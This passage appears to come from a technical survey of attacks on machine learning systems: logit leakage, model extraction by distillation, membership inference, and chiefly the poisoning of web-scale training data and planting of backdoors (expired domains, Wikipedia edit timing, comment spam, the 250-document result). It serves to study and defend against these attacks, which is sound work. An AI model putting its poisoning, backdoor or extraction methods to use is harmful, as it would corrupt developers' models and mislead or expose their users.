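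Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that an interface of this kind leaks slightly more than had been assumed, because computers round numbers. With exact arithmetic, an attacker who sees only tokens could learn only the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to all of them never changes which is highest. In the common 32-bit format, however, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. Logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as logits of 29.875 and 27.875, but once a bias pushes them close to 32, the two pairs round differently and a different token can have the highest logit.

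Chen and Gong recovered two original logits exactly with at most 52 queries. They succeeded on all 128 test inputs with a small open model in each of three widely used serving programs. Their method assumes that the service always picks the highest-scoring token and computes the same scores whenever a query is repeated. Finlayson and colleagues saw OpenAI's interface return different scores for the same query, which would interfere with the method. A provider can also suppress the leak by subtracting the highest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

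Interfaces still vary a lot in what they return. Many interfaces to leading models expose the top 20 scores, according to *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026). In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log probabilities from a single reply to tell which number format a model computes in. But OpenAI warns in its developer reference, *Create chat completion*, that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities.

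Logit bias is also still available. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) used it in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* to test models that hide their probabilities. On a question with two possible answers, one biased query reveals whether the hidden probability is above a chosen threshold. An assessor should therefore check these settings for each model a product uses, rather than once for the provider.

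### Copying behaviour by distillation

Most people who copy a language model want its capabilities and have little use for its exact parameters. They can copy those capabilities by distillation, with the target as the teacher and the copy as the student. Developers also distil their own models, which *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) describes as transferring the knowledge of a large and complex model to a much smaller one.

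If the teacher returns all its probabilities, training adjusts the student to minimise

loss = −Σ q_k log r_k, summed over all tokens k

where q_k is the teacher's probability for token k and r_k is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Imagine that the teacher, asked to continue "The capital of Australia is", gives "Canberra" 0.90, "Sydney" 0.07 and "Melbourne" 0.02. A label would record only "Canberra", and the student would learn to be certain of it. The full scores also show how unsure the teacher is and which mistakes it considers plausible, so a single example teaches the student something about every token in the vocabulary.

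A student can learn the same thing from text alone, but it takes more queries. If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, an attacker who asks the same question 1,000 times will see "Sydney" about 70 times and can estimate its probability to within about 0.01. An attacker who has recovered the final layer would need fewer queries to get the full scores for a new prompt, because the scores of some tokens determine all the rest. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it would take about 800 queries instead of 20,000.

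The student copies only behaviour that shows up in the answers it trains on. It may have a different architecture, and it has to extrapolate on rare inputs. For example, the copy of the small network made with 1,112 queries did worse on random inputs. The student doesn't inherit separate classifiers that screen the teacher's inputs and outputs, though it may learn to refuse some requests as the teacher does. If the trigger for a backdoor in the teacher never occurs in the queries, the student probably won't have the backdoor, so a clean copy is poor evidence that the original is clean.

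In their 2024 post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that distilling a model would generally not be more cost-effective than training one's own. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the distillation campaigns that AI developers reported in 2026.

### Preparing an attack on a copy

A copy also makes the original easier to attack. Suppose the spam filter above blocks any message with p over 0.5, and the attacker's message, x = (1, 0), scores 0.924. The recovered parameters show that w·x + b is about 2.5 for this message and that each unit added to the second input lowers it by about 1. The attacker can calculate from these values that raising the second input a little above 2.5 gets the message through. The filter's owner sees three harmless-looking queries and then a message that passes.

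An inexact copy, or surrogate, is enough for preparing attack inputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues set out the general approach in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). A direct attack sends thousands of trial inputs to the interface. With a surrogate, the attacker can test these inputs on their own computer and compute the surrogate's exact gradients.

As a result, stateful detection has much less evidence to use. Building the surrogate takes queries, but these can be varied and look ordinary. For logistic regressions and small neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues chose all their queries in advance, so an attacker could send them as one batch. Against a language model, the attacker may not need to query the target at all, since they can download an open model and use it as the surrogate.

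An attack developed on a copy may not transfer, meaning that an input that works on the copy may fail on the target. Transfer depends on how similar the two models are in training data and design, and on any other safeguards between the user and the target. A prompt that gets past the refusals of a downloaded model may still be blocked by a separate classifier that the attacker has no copy of. A transfer rate measured between two models is therefore weak evidence about a third. A defender learns more by preparing inputs on the models an attacker is most likely to use as stand-ins and counting how many succeed against the real system.

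Even a low transfer rate can suit an attacker who wants to avoid being flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues' redesigned version of RayS set off a commercial image filter 79 times per picture. If each input prepared on a surrogate succeeds independently with probability s, the attacker can expect (1 − s)/s failures before the first success. That is 49 failures at a transfer rate of 2%, and fewer than 79 at any rate above 1.25%. Real attempts are not independent, since a picture that fails once may fail for a reason that affects every version of it. Still, a defender should not conclude from a 2% transfer rate that the surrogate route is harmless.

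### What queries reveal about training data

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Many of these attacks use the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on examples it was trained on. When the interface returns only labels, the attacker can use a record's distance to the decision boundary instead, because training examples often lie further from it. Some attacks measure this distance with HopSkipJump, which takes many queries per record.

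*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) gets the distance to the boundary from a single query when the service explains its decisions. LIME, a common type of explanation, fits a small linear model around the customer's input to show which features mattered. The attacker can calculate the distance from that linear model. For the spam filter it would be |w·x + b| divided by the length of w, which is 0.22 for the query (0, 0) and 1.12 for (1, 0). The attacker then only has to decide how large a distance indicates membership.

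The attack reached success rates of up to 0.95 in tests on four tabular datasets and two image datasets. But setting the threshold is demanding, because the attacker needs at least about 30 records and has to know whether each one was in the training data.

Success rates can also make membership tests look more reliable than they are when members are rare. Suppose a test is right about 95% of members and 95% of non-members, and one candidate in 100 is a member. Among 10,000 candidates, it correctly flags 95 members but also wrongly flags 495 non-members, so only 16% of the candidates it flags were in the training data.

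Surrogates help here as well. Hamdache and colleagues describe an earlier attack, OSLO, that sends the target only one query per record but first trains a set of surrogates. Its image experiments used 25,000 examples for this training. Another attack, LoMime, sends the target up to a million queries to copy it, then tests any number of records on the copy.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the same trade-off on a face recognition model. Reconstructing a recognisable face of one person in the training data took about 20,600 queries with an existing attack, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, after which they could reconstruct every face offline, so copying takes fewer queries for an attacker who wants three or more faces.

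Some models expose their training data more directly. Kernel logistic regression stores some of its training examples among its parameters, and Tramèr and colleagues recovered images of handwritten digits just by copying such a model. A language model doesn't store documents this way, but it may have memorised passages that appeared often in its training data and be able to continue them word for word from the opening lines. An attacker who has no other copy of the passage must then judge whether the output is genuine or invented.

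Scores can also reveal details of the current input, which is a separate risk from leaking training data. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed three open models an image and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. Simple classifiers could use the models' highest scores to predict properties of the object that the question had not mentioned, such as its material and size. A product that returns scores could similarly expose confidential material that it adds to a user's prompt, although the experiments covered only images.

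Membership inference could also be useful to web attackers. With a reliable test for text, they could check whether a page they planted had ended up in a released model's training data. The results of Hamdache and colleagues don't show that such a test exists, because they come from classifiers that work on tables and images and explain their decisions.

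## Whether text planted on the web reaches a training set

Planted text affects a model only if a developer trains on it. Most early papers on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change part of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could do this in two cases where the attacker knows in advance what developers will download. Someone who posts on ordinary websites doesn't know this and has to post a lot of text. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how much.

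### Buying an address that a dataset lists

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a name. The maintainers leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. LAION-5B, for instance, lists five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what an address returns after the maintainer has collected it, so the maintainer and a later user see different images.

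The simplest way to do this is to buy a lapsed domain. The buyer can't change the captions, because they are in the list, but can pick domains whose images have useful captions. Anyone who downloads the dataset while the buyer keeps the domain gets the buyer's images.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy.

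| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
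| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000 images) for $60 a year by first buying the domains that hosted the most images per dollar.

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones can have them too. COYO-700M was released during the study, on 30 August 2022, and on that day an attacker could have bought the domains for 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the domains had expired before they finished.

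Buying a dataset's expired domains works as an attack only if people are still downloading the images. To check whether they are, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, without ever returning an image. Their server received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary crawlers. They therefore counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and if those images made up at least half of that address's requests. Even by this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

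They also checked that replacing images without changing their captions is enough to poison a model. They trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had swapped 1,000 images for each of 20 targets. For ten targets, they tried to make the model misclassify a chosen picture and succeeded with six. For the other ten, they tried to make a widely used safety filter classify a harmless picture as indecent and succeeded with nine. A thousand images is 0.00025% of the dataset, a fortieth of the share they could have bought control of for $60.

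The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference objected that the attack works only where nobody checks the integrity of the downloaded files. Carlini and colleagues replied that this was true of every large dataset from the previous decade. The objection is a fair criticism of the paper's novelty, but people who used those datasets were still vulnerable.

By the time the paper appeared at the conference in 2024, six of the ten datasets (the four from LAION and the two Conceptual Captions sets, CC-3M and Conceptual 12M) had added hashes, short codes that show whether a file has changed. Three further datasets had come out in 2023 without hashes. The most popular download program could check hashes, but the check was optional, so an assessor should ask whether the developer ran it on the copy used for training.

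Split-view poisoning matters less for language models trained only on text. Common Crawl distributes the pages it has saved rather than a list of addresses, so buying a domain after a crawl doesn't change the saved text. The buyer, like any other site owner, can only hope that the next crawl includes their pages.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site but publishes complete copies, which developers download. When the study took place, it began copying the English edition on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, half of it within about five minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a copy. In frontrunning, the attacker makes the edit shortly before Wikipedia copies the article. Editors may remove it from the live site minutes later, but it stays in that copy permanently.

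The attack depends on predicting when Wikipedia will copy a particular article. Making a snapshot takes nearly a day. Several programs work in parallel, and each goes through its share of the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Wikipedia also announces when each snapshot starts. An article's turn therefore comes about as long after the start as it did last time:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀)

Here t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, t′₀ is the start of the previous one, and t′ is when that previous snapshot reached the article. Wikipedia doesn't publish t′, but Carlini and colleagues could narrow it down by checking which edits the previous snapshot included and which it missed. Allowing for errors in both steps, they could predict an article's turn to within about an hour on average. Roughly 32% of reverted edits last longer than that.

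An attacker has to make an edit before the page is copied for the snapshot, but not so early that someone may remove it first. Carlini and colleagues looked for the timing that best balanced these risks and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would reach the snapshot.

They derived this figure from public records, without editing anything. Some of their assumptions make it too low. They always used the end of the possible range for an article's turn that was less favourable to the attacker, allowed one try per article, and assumed that editors always undid the most recent change. Their records also cover only edits that somebody noticed and undid, and a subtle falsehood might last longer.

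Other assumptions make the estimate too high. It is based on the best timing, chosen with hindsight, and ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users. So 6.5% is best read as the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds, about 1 in 15. Nobody could edit every article at the right moment and so poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The attacker also doesn't know which snapshot a developer will use, and may have to repeat the edit for several of them.

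Carlini and colleagues repeated the estimate for 35 other language editions of Wikipedia and got results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two were easier to poison than the English edition. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so developers working in smaller languages have more reason to worry.

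Wikipedia's share of English training data has shrunk. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, 1.5% of the Pile, a later text collection, and only a tiny fraction of the documents in Dolma 3. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness before publication. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or holding the copy back until editors had reviewed it, but did not report that Wikipedia had adopted either change.

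### The odds for a single comment

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who has no list or timetable to work from and uses software to post comments on other people's websites. They split the inclusion probability into three terms:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first term is the chance that a page in the crawl takes comments. The second is the chance that the comment remains after a program extracts the text from the page. The third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. The method is called HalfLife.

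To estimate the first term, they took 200 files from a late-2025 Common Crawl release, scanned 181,857 pages for signs of comment software, and found comments on 3.4% of the pages. For the other two terms, they replaced real comments in the saved pages with question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the text extractor and three filters that the makers of Dolma 3 used. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

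The table applies their percentages to 100,000 crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English test | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues set a target of 250 poisoned documents, the number that Souly, Rando and colleagues found in 2025 to be sufficient to plant a backdoor. Reaching that target would take the attacker roughly 187,000 attempts.

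Each attempt means loading a random page from the crawl. Software can skip the 96.6% of pages that have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, 3.4% of the 187,000 attempts. This would take much less work than posting on every page and leave far fewer traces.

However, a page that shows comments may not accept one from a stranger. In a separate count by platform, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment software, but only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. If the same share held in the main sample, the attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments. This correction is rough because the sizes of the two samples are inconsistent, but the result falls within the paper's more cautious estimate of 100,000 to a million pages.

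Whether a page passed the filters depended much more on the rest of the page than on the comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4.1 to rewrite planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the comments' survival. A short comment makes up little of the text that the classifier scores, so the attacker benefits from the quality of the rest of the page. For the same reason, a developer can't expect a stricter quality threshold to remove planted comments without also removing good pages.

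Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that share, but the comparison shows that comment sections are a larger target than Wikipedia, and no single group of editors watches them.

The estimate may overstate an attacker's odds in two ways. First, Graf and colleagues never posted on a real website, for ethical reasons. They tested posting on their own installations of WordPress, the most common platform, with default settings, and automated posts went through without an account. Real sites may run spam filters or hold comments for approval, which a saved page doesn't show. Second, the sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already saved, but an attacker needs the crawler to return after the comment appears.

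The last term comes from one open set of filters. It could be higher or lower for other developers, who use different filters and keep most of them secret. A developer who drops all comments before filtering would bring the inclusion probability close to zero. But attackers who know the sources of an open collection can choose their pages accordingly. They may also find it easier to flood the web in a language with few pages.

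### Why advertisements fail

Instead of using comment forms, an attacker could try to place text on other people's pages by buying advertisements. Graf and colleagues applied the same method to advertisements that networks place automatically. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that fetch the advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders. Most of the rest were impossible to classify, a few were image banners, and none contained a text advertisement.

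Some crawlers do run scripts, so they loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was either stray code or topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no advertisement to show. No advertiser's words reached the extracted text in either test. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which publishers put in the page itself and crawlers process like any other text.

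### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this step removes poison. They planted four types of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time.

| Intended effect on the model | What had to survive | Pages | Survived |
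|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense replies after a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
| Harmful replies after a trigger | Trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| Belief that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes text that looks odd and keeps text that reads as ordinary information. In the third case, the harmful content survived in 70% of pages, but usually without the trigger meant to activate it. A false claim in fluent English reads as ordinary information, so the rewriting model is likely to keep it.

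Given these rates and the earlier odds, an attacker who wants 250 surviving pages would need about 290,000 attempts for the false claim, but more than 15 million for the nonsense replies. Both figures hold only if the developer trains on the rewritten version alone, because keeping the original page in the collection would also keep the poison.

### From the training set to the model's answers

Getting text into the collection doesn't guarantee that the model will behave differently. Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of rivals: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that all favoured the same company, planted 40 in the training data and kept 20 for testing. They then compared the probability the model gave to an answer with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A score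 of 50% means no preference, and a higher score means the model preferred the attacker's choice more often than its rival.

They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3, then post-trained each model on clean data. These results are for the largest model.

| Poison rate (share of tokens) | Score after pretraining | Change | Score after post-training | Change |
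|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | | 51.3% | |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | +11.2 | 53.6% | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | +18.7 | 54.6% | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | +19.0 | 54.0% | +2.6 |

After pretraining, the poison clearly worked, even at the lowest rate. At the highest rate it shifted the score by 19 points, which clean post-training reduced to 2.6. The effects of the three rates are also hard to tell apart after post-training, although the highest rate is 100 times the lowest. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, I would not treat a difference of two or three points as firm evidence of a lasting effect.

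Larger models retained less of the poison's effect after post-training. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest kept under 15%. The results above come from texts laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. Texts without user and assistant labels were less conspicuous and worked almost as well after pretraining, but post-training completely removed their effect in the largest model.

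This is encouraging for developers, with some reservations. All the models were tiny by commercial standards, and the trend across five sizes may not continue in larger models. Post-training covered safety and general chat, and different data might remove more or less of the preference. The result may also not extend from a preference between two companies to a backdoor, because post-training may leave a backdoor intact if the trigger doesn't appear in the post-training data.

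The training test also used far more poison than the 250 documents in the cost estimate. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest poisoning rate amounts to about 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is more than 10,000 comments in the final collection. To get that many in, an attacker would have to post around 260,000 comments, which would take nearly 8 million attempts on random pages. The highest rate would take 100 times as many. Graf and colleagues showed that comments can reach a collection and that comment-like text can shift a small model, but not that an attacker could cheaply do both together.

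### Public attempts so far

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. They found one such domain in CC-3M, and its new owner answered every image request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, though they could examine only a sample of the domains with changed images.

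Some campaigners now try to poison training data openly. Poison Fountain started in early January 2026 by asking website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to poisoned data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data consists of program code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for large American AI companies. According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, they took the idea from the finding that a few documents can be enough to poison a model.

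Site owners who join the campaign serve whole documents of poison, so the filters assess the poison without the surrounding page that helps a comment get through. A developer can also collect samples from the public feed and search the crawl for similar text. In January, Landymore considered it unclear how many sites would take part and whether companies could easily sift the material out.

Other site owners use similar tools mainly to defend themselves against crawlers that overload their servers. Alden (2026) explains in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* that iocaine, the text generator mentioned earlier, feeds such crawlers nonsense to try to make scraping too expensive to be worthwhile. It can raise the cost of scraping even if all the text is filtered out, because the crawler's operator still pays to collect and sort it.

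*Anti-AI in the Wild* counted 151 data-poisoning actions and 64 actions involving tarpits, most of them with tools that generate text or code. It also notes that no one had previously measured what such tools produce once deployed. People arguing online about whether the output would get past the filters had little evidence.

The best-known success of the protest movement probably did not involve training. Members of r/poisonai, a group on the discussion site Reddit, post absurd false news in the hope that AI models will learn it. The group dates from January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers when Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* described it. In June, the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that the US president had died of rabies on the 7th. The title of OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data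 Poisoning* (2026) calls this data poisoning, but the entry attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data" without specifying which. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, the answer cited two websites. Those citations and the short time between the supposed death and the answer suggest that the system had searched the web and repeated what it found.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who ran a similar experiment. He spent 20 minutes writing a page that named him the best hot-dog eater in his profession, and leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. No developer crawls the web, trains a model and releases it in a day, so the chatbots must have read the page while answering. Chatbots have also repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, but they too may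 have read those claims while answering rather than learned them in training.

None of these accounts shows that planted text changed a deployed model through its training. It could still have happened, because outsiders can't inspect most developers' training data and a poisoned answer may look like an ordinary mistake. To demonstrate it convincingly, someone would have to plant a claim that appeared nowhere else on the web, then test a model trained after the claim was published, with web search switched off. The model would also have to repeat the claim more often than an otherwise similar model that had never trained on it, and only the developer could arrange that comparison.

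## How much poisoned text it takes to change a trained model

Outsiders can't easily tell whether planted text has changed a deployed model, but researchers can measure how much poisoned text an attack needs by training their own models with and without it and comparing them. They first expressed this amount as a share of the training data. Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more for simple backdoors, and the two measures lead to very different estimates of the amount needed for the largest models.

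### Poison as a share of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining tokens but knows nothing about the model's design and cannot influence post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including about 100 million poisoned tokens at random positions. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first on good answers and then on comparisons between better and worse ones.

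Each poisoned model received one of four attacks:

- Denial of service: after a trigger, the model answers with gibberish.
- Context extraction: after a trigger, the model repeats the text it was given, which may include an operator's confidential instructions.
- Jailbreaking: after a trigger, the model complies with harmful requests.
- Belief manipulation: the model prefers one product to another or gets a factual comparison wrong. There is no trigger, so the attack affects every user who asks about the topic.

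All the attacks except jailbreaking still had a measurable effect after post-training. That standard is weak enough that even the small preference shifts left after post-training in Graf and colleagues' models might meet it. The jailbreaking trigger changed how the 7-billion-parameter model answered a harmful request, but the answer was incoherent.

The effect of the denial-of-service attack was much stronger than that. To detect gibberish, Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

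perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), summed over the N tokens of the text

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to token i. A perplexity of 100 means that a typical token had a probability of 1%, and Zhang and colleagues counted any reply with a higher perplexity as gibberish. Even after post-training, up to 100% of the poisoned models' replies were gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger. Replies to prompts without the trigger were indistinguishable from a clean model's by this measure, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't notice the attack in ordinary tests.

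Denial of service also persisted at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about 1 million tokens. But all the models trained on the same amount of data, so a lower share always meant fewer poisoned tokens, and the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of tokens mattered. The difference between the two is enormous for a large commercial model. An attacker who needs 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token collection would have to plant 11 billion tokens, far more than anyone could put in comment sections.

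### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed while the training data grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making the best use of a computing budget. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

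For each model size, the researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues used the denial-of-service attack on all 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, and averaged 1,680 tokens. To test a model, they had it continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

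| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of the 600M model's data | Share of the 13B model's data | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 168,000 | 0.0014% | 0.00006% | Failed at every size |
| 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | Worked at every size |
| 500 | 840,000 | 0.0070% | 0.00032% | Worked at every size |

The attack failed on the smallest model when 0.0014% of the training text was poisoned, but worked on the largest at 0.00016%, about a ninth of that share. So the share of poisoned text alone did not determine whether the attack worked.

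The number of poisoned documents needed was only roughly constant across model sizes. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, published charts with its summary showing that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the larger ones. The attack began to affect the two largest models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. With 500 documents, the increase in perplexity was similar in all four sizes.

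These documents were also more than 30 times as long as the comments in Graf and colleagues' cost estimate, which borrowed the target of 250. The experiment doesn't show whether 250 comments of about 50 tokens each would be enough. If success depends on the total number of tokens, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments. Anthropic points out that attackers who could be sure of getting one page into the training data could make it longer, so their main difficulty is getting any page in.

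### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger. To save computing time, they resumed training from a published checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, saved halfway through its original training, and added poisoned examples to the data. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. The success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than on the poison rate.

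The model needed more poisoned examples to learn a backdoor when many of them arrived in the same batch. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, so 50 poisoned examples in one batch produce a single adjustment. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of successive adjustments to learn. In their most extreme test, every example in a batch was poisoned, and the model needed about four such batches, or about 4,100 poisoned examples at 1,024 per batch. Developers normally shuffle their data, which helps an attacker by spreading the poisoned documents over many batches.

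The extreme test also gave nearly the same result after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training batches, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen made no clear difference.

The same pattern appeared when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples in total. In all three cases the success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A formula they fitted to these results is

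success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, 100 times as much data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. It is useful only for this kind of comparison, because with its rounded constants it predicts that fewer than 40 poisoned examples would be enough.

The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, had a much larger effect. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate tested, but only 20 at the highest.

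### What further clean training removes

When Pythia continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100% over at least 1,700 batches. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed into the earlier batches, though all the mixtures had worked almost equally well at first. A high success rate just after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

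Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first, some of the models switched language after phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but this soon became rare. Poison from early in pretraining may therefore be harder to find than poison from the end, because a tester who tries a phrase similar to the trigger will rarely activate the backdoor.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour weakened it much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples were enough to bring it below 30%. But a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write these examples, because they teach the model the exact opposite of the backdoor.

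Ordinary safety training consists largely of harmful requests and refusals, so a developer provides this kind of correction against jailbreaking even without knowing about the attack. That may be why jailbreaking was the only attack that did not persist in Zhang and colleagues' models. Ordinary post-training includes no similar correction for a model that produces gibberish after a phrase the developer doesn't know.

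Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a pretrained model, but they did not post-train their 72 models, so they did not show that the backdoor would survive until release. The closest evidence on survival comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose denial-of-service attack survived post-training when poison made up 0.001% of the training data. That is one million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, a little over twice as many as their 250. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and different poison.

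### Why more clean data doesn't dilute the poison

A larger model sees more clean text for each poisoned document, which should weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues propose that larger models offset this by learning more from each example. They cite Bowen and colleagues, who found that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data.

This is probably only part of the explanation. The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models needed about the same number of poisoned documents whether they trained on half or twice the usual amount of clean data. Model size was constant in these comparisons, so greater learning ability can't have offset the fourfold difference in clean data, and the extra clean data must have done little to dilute the poison.

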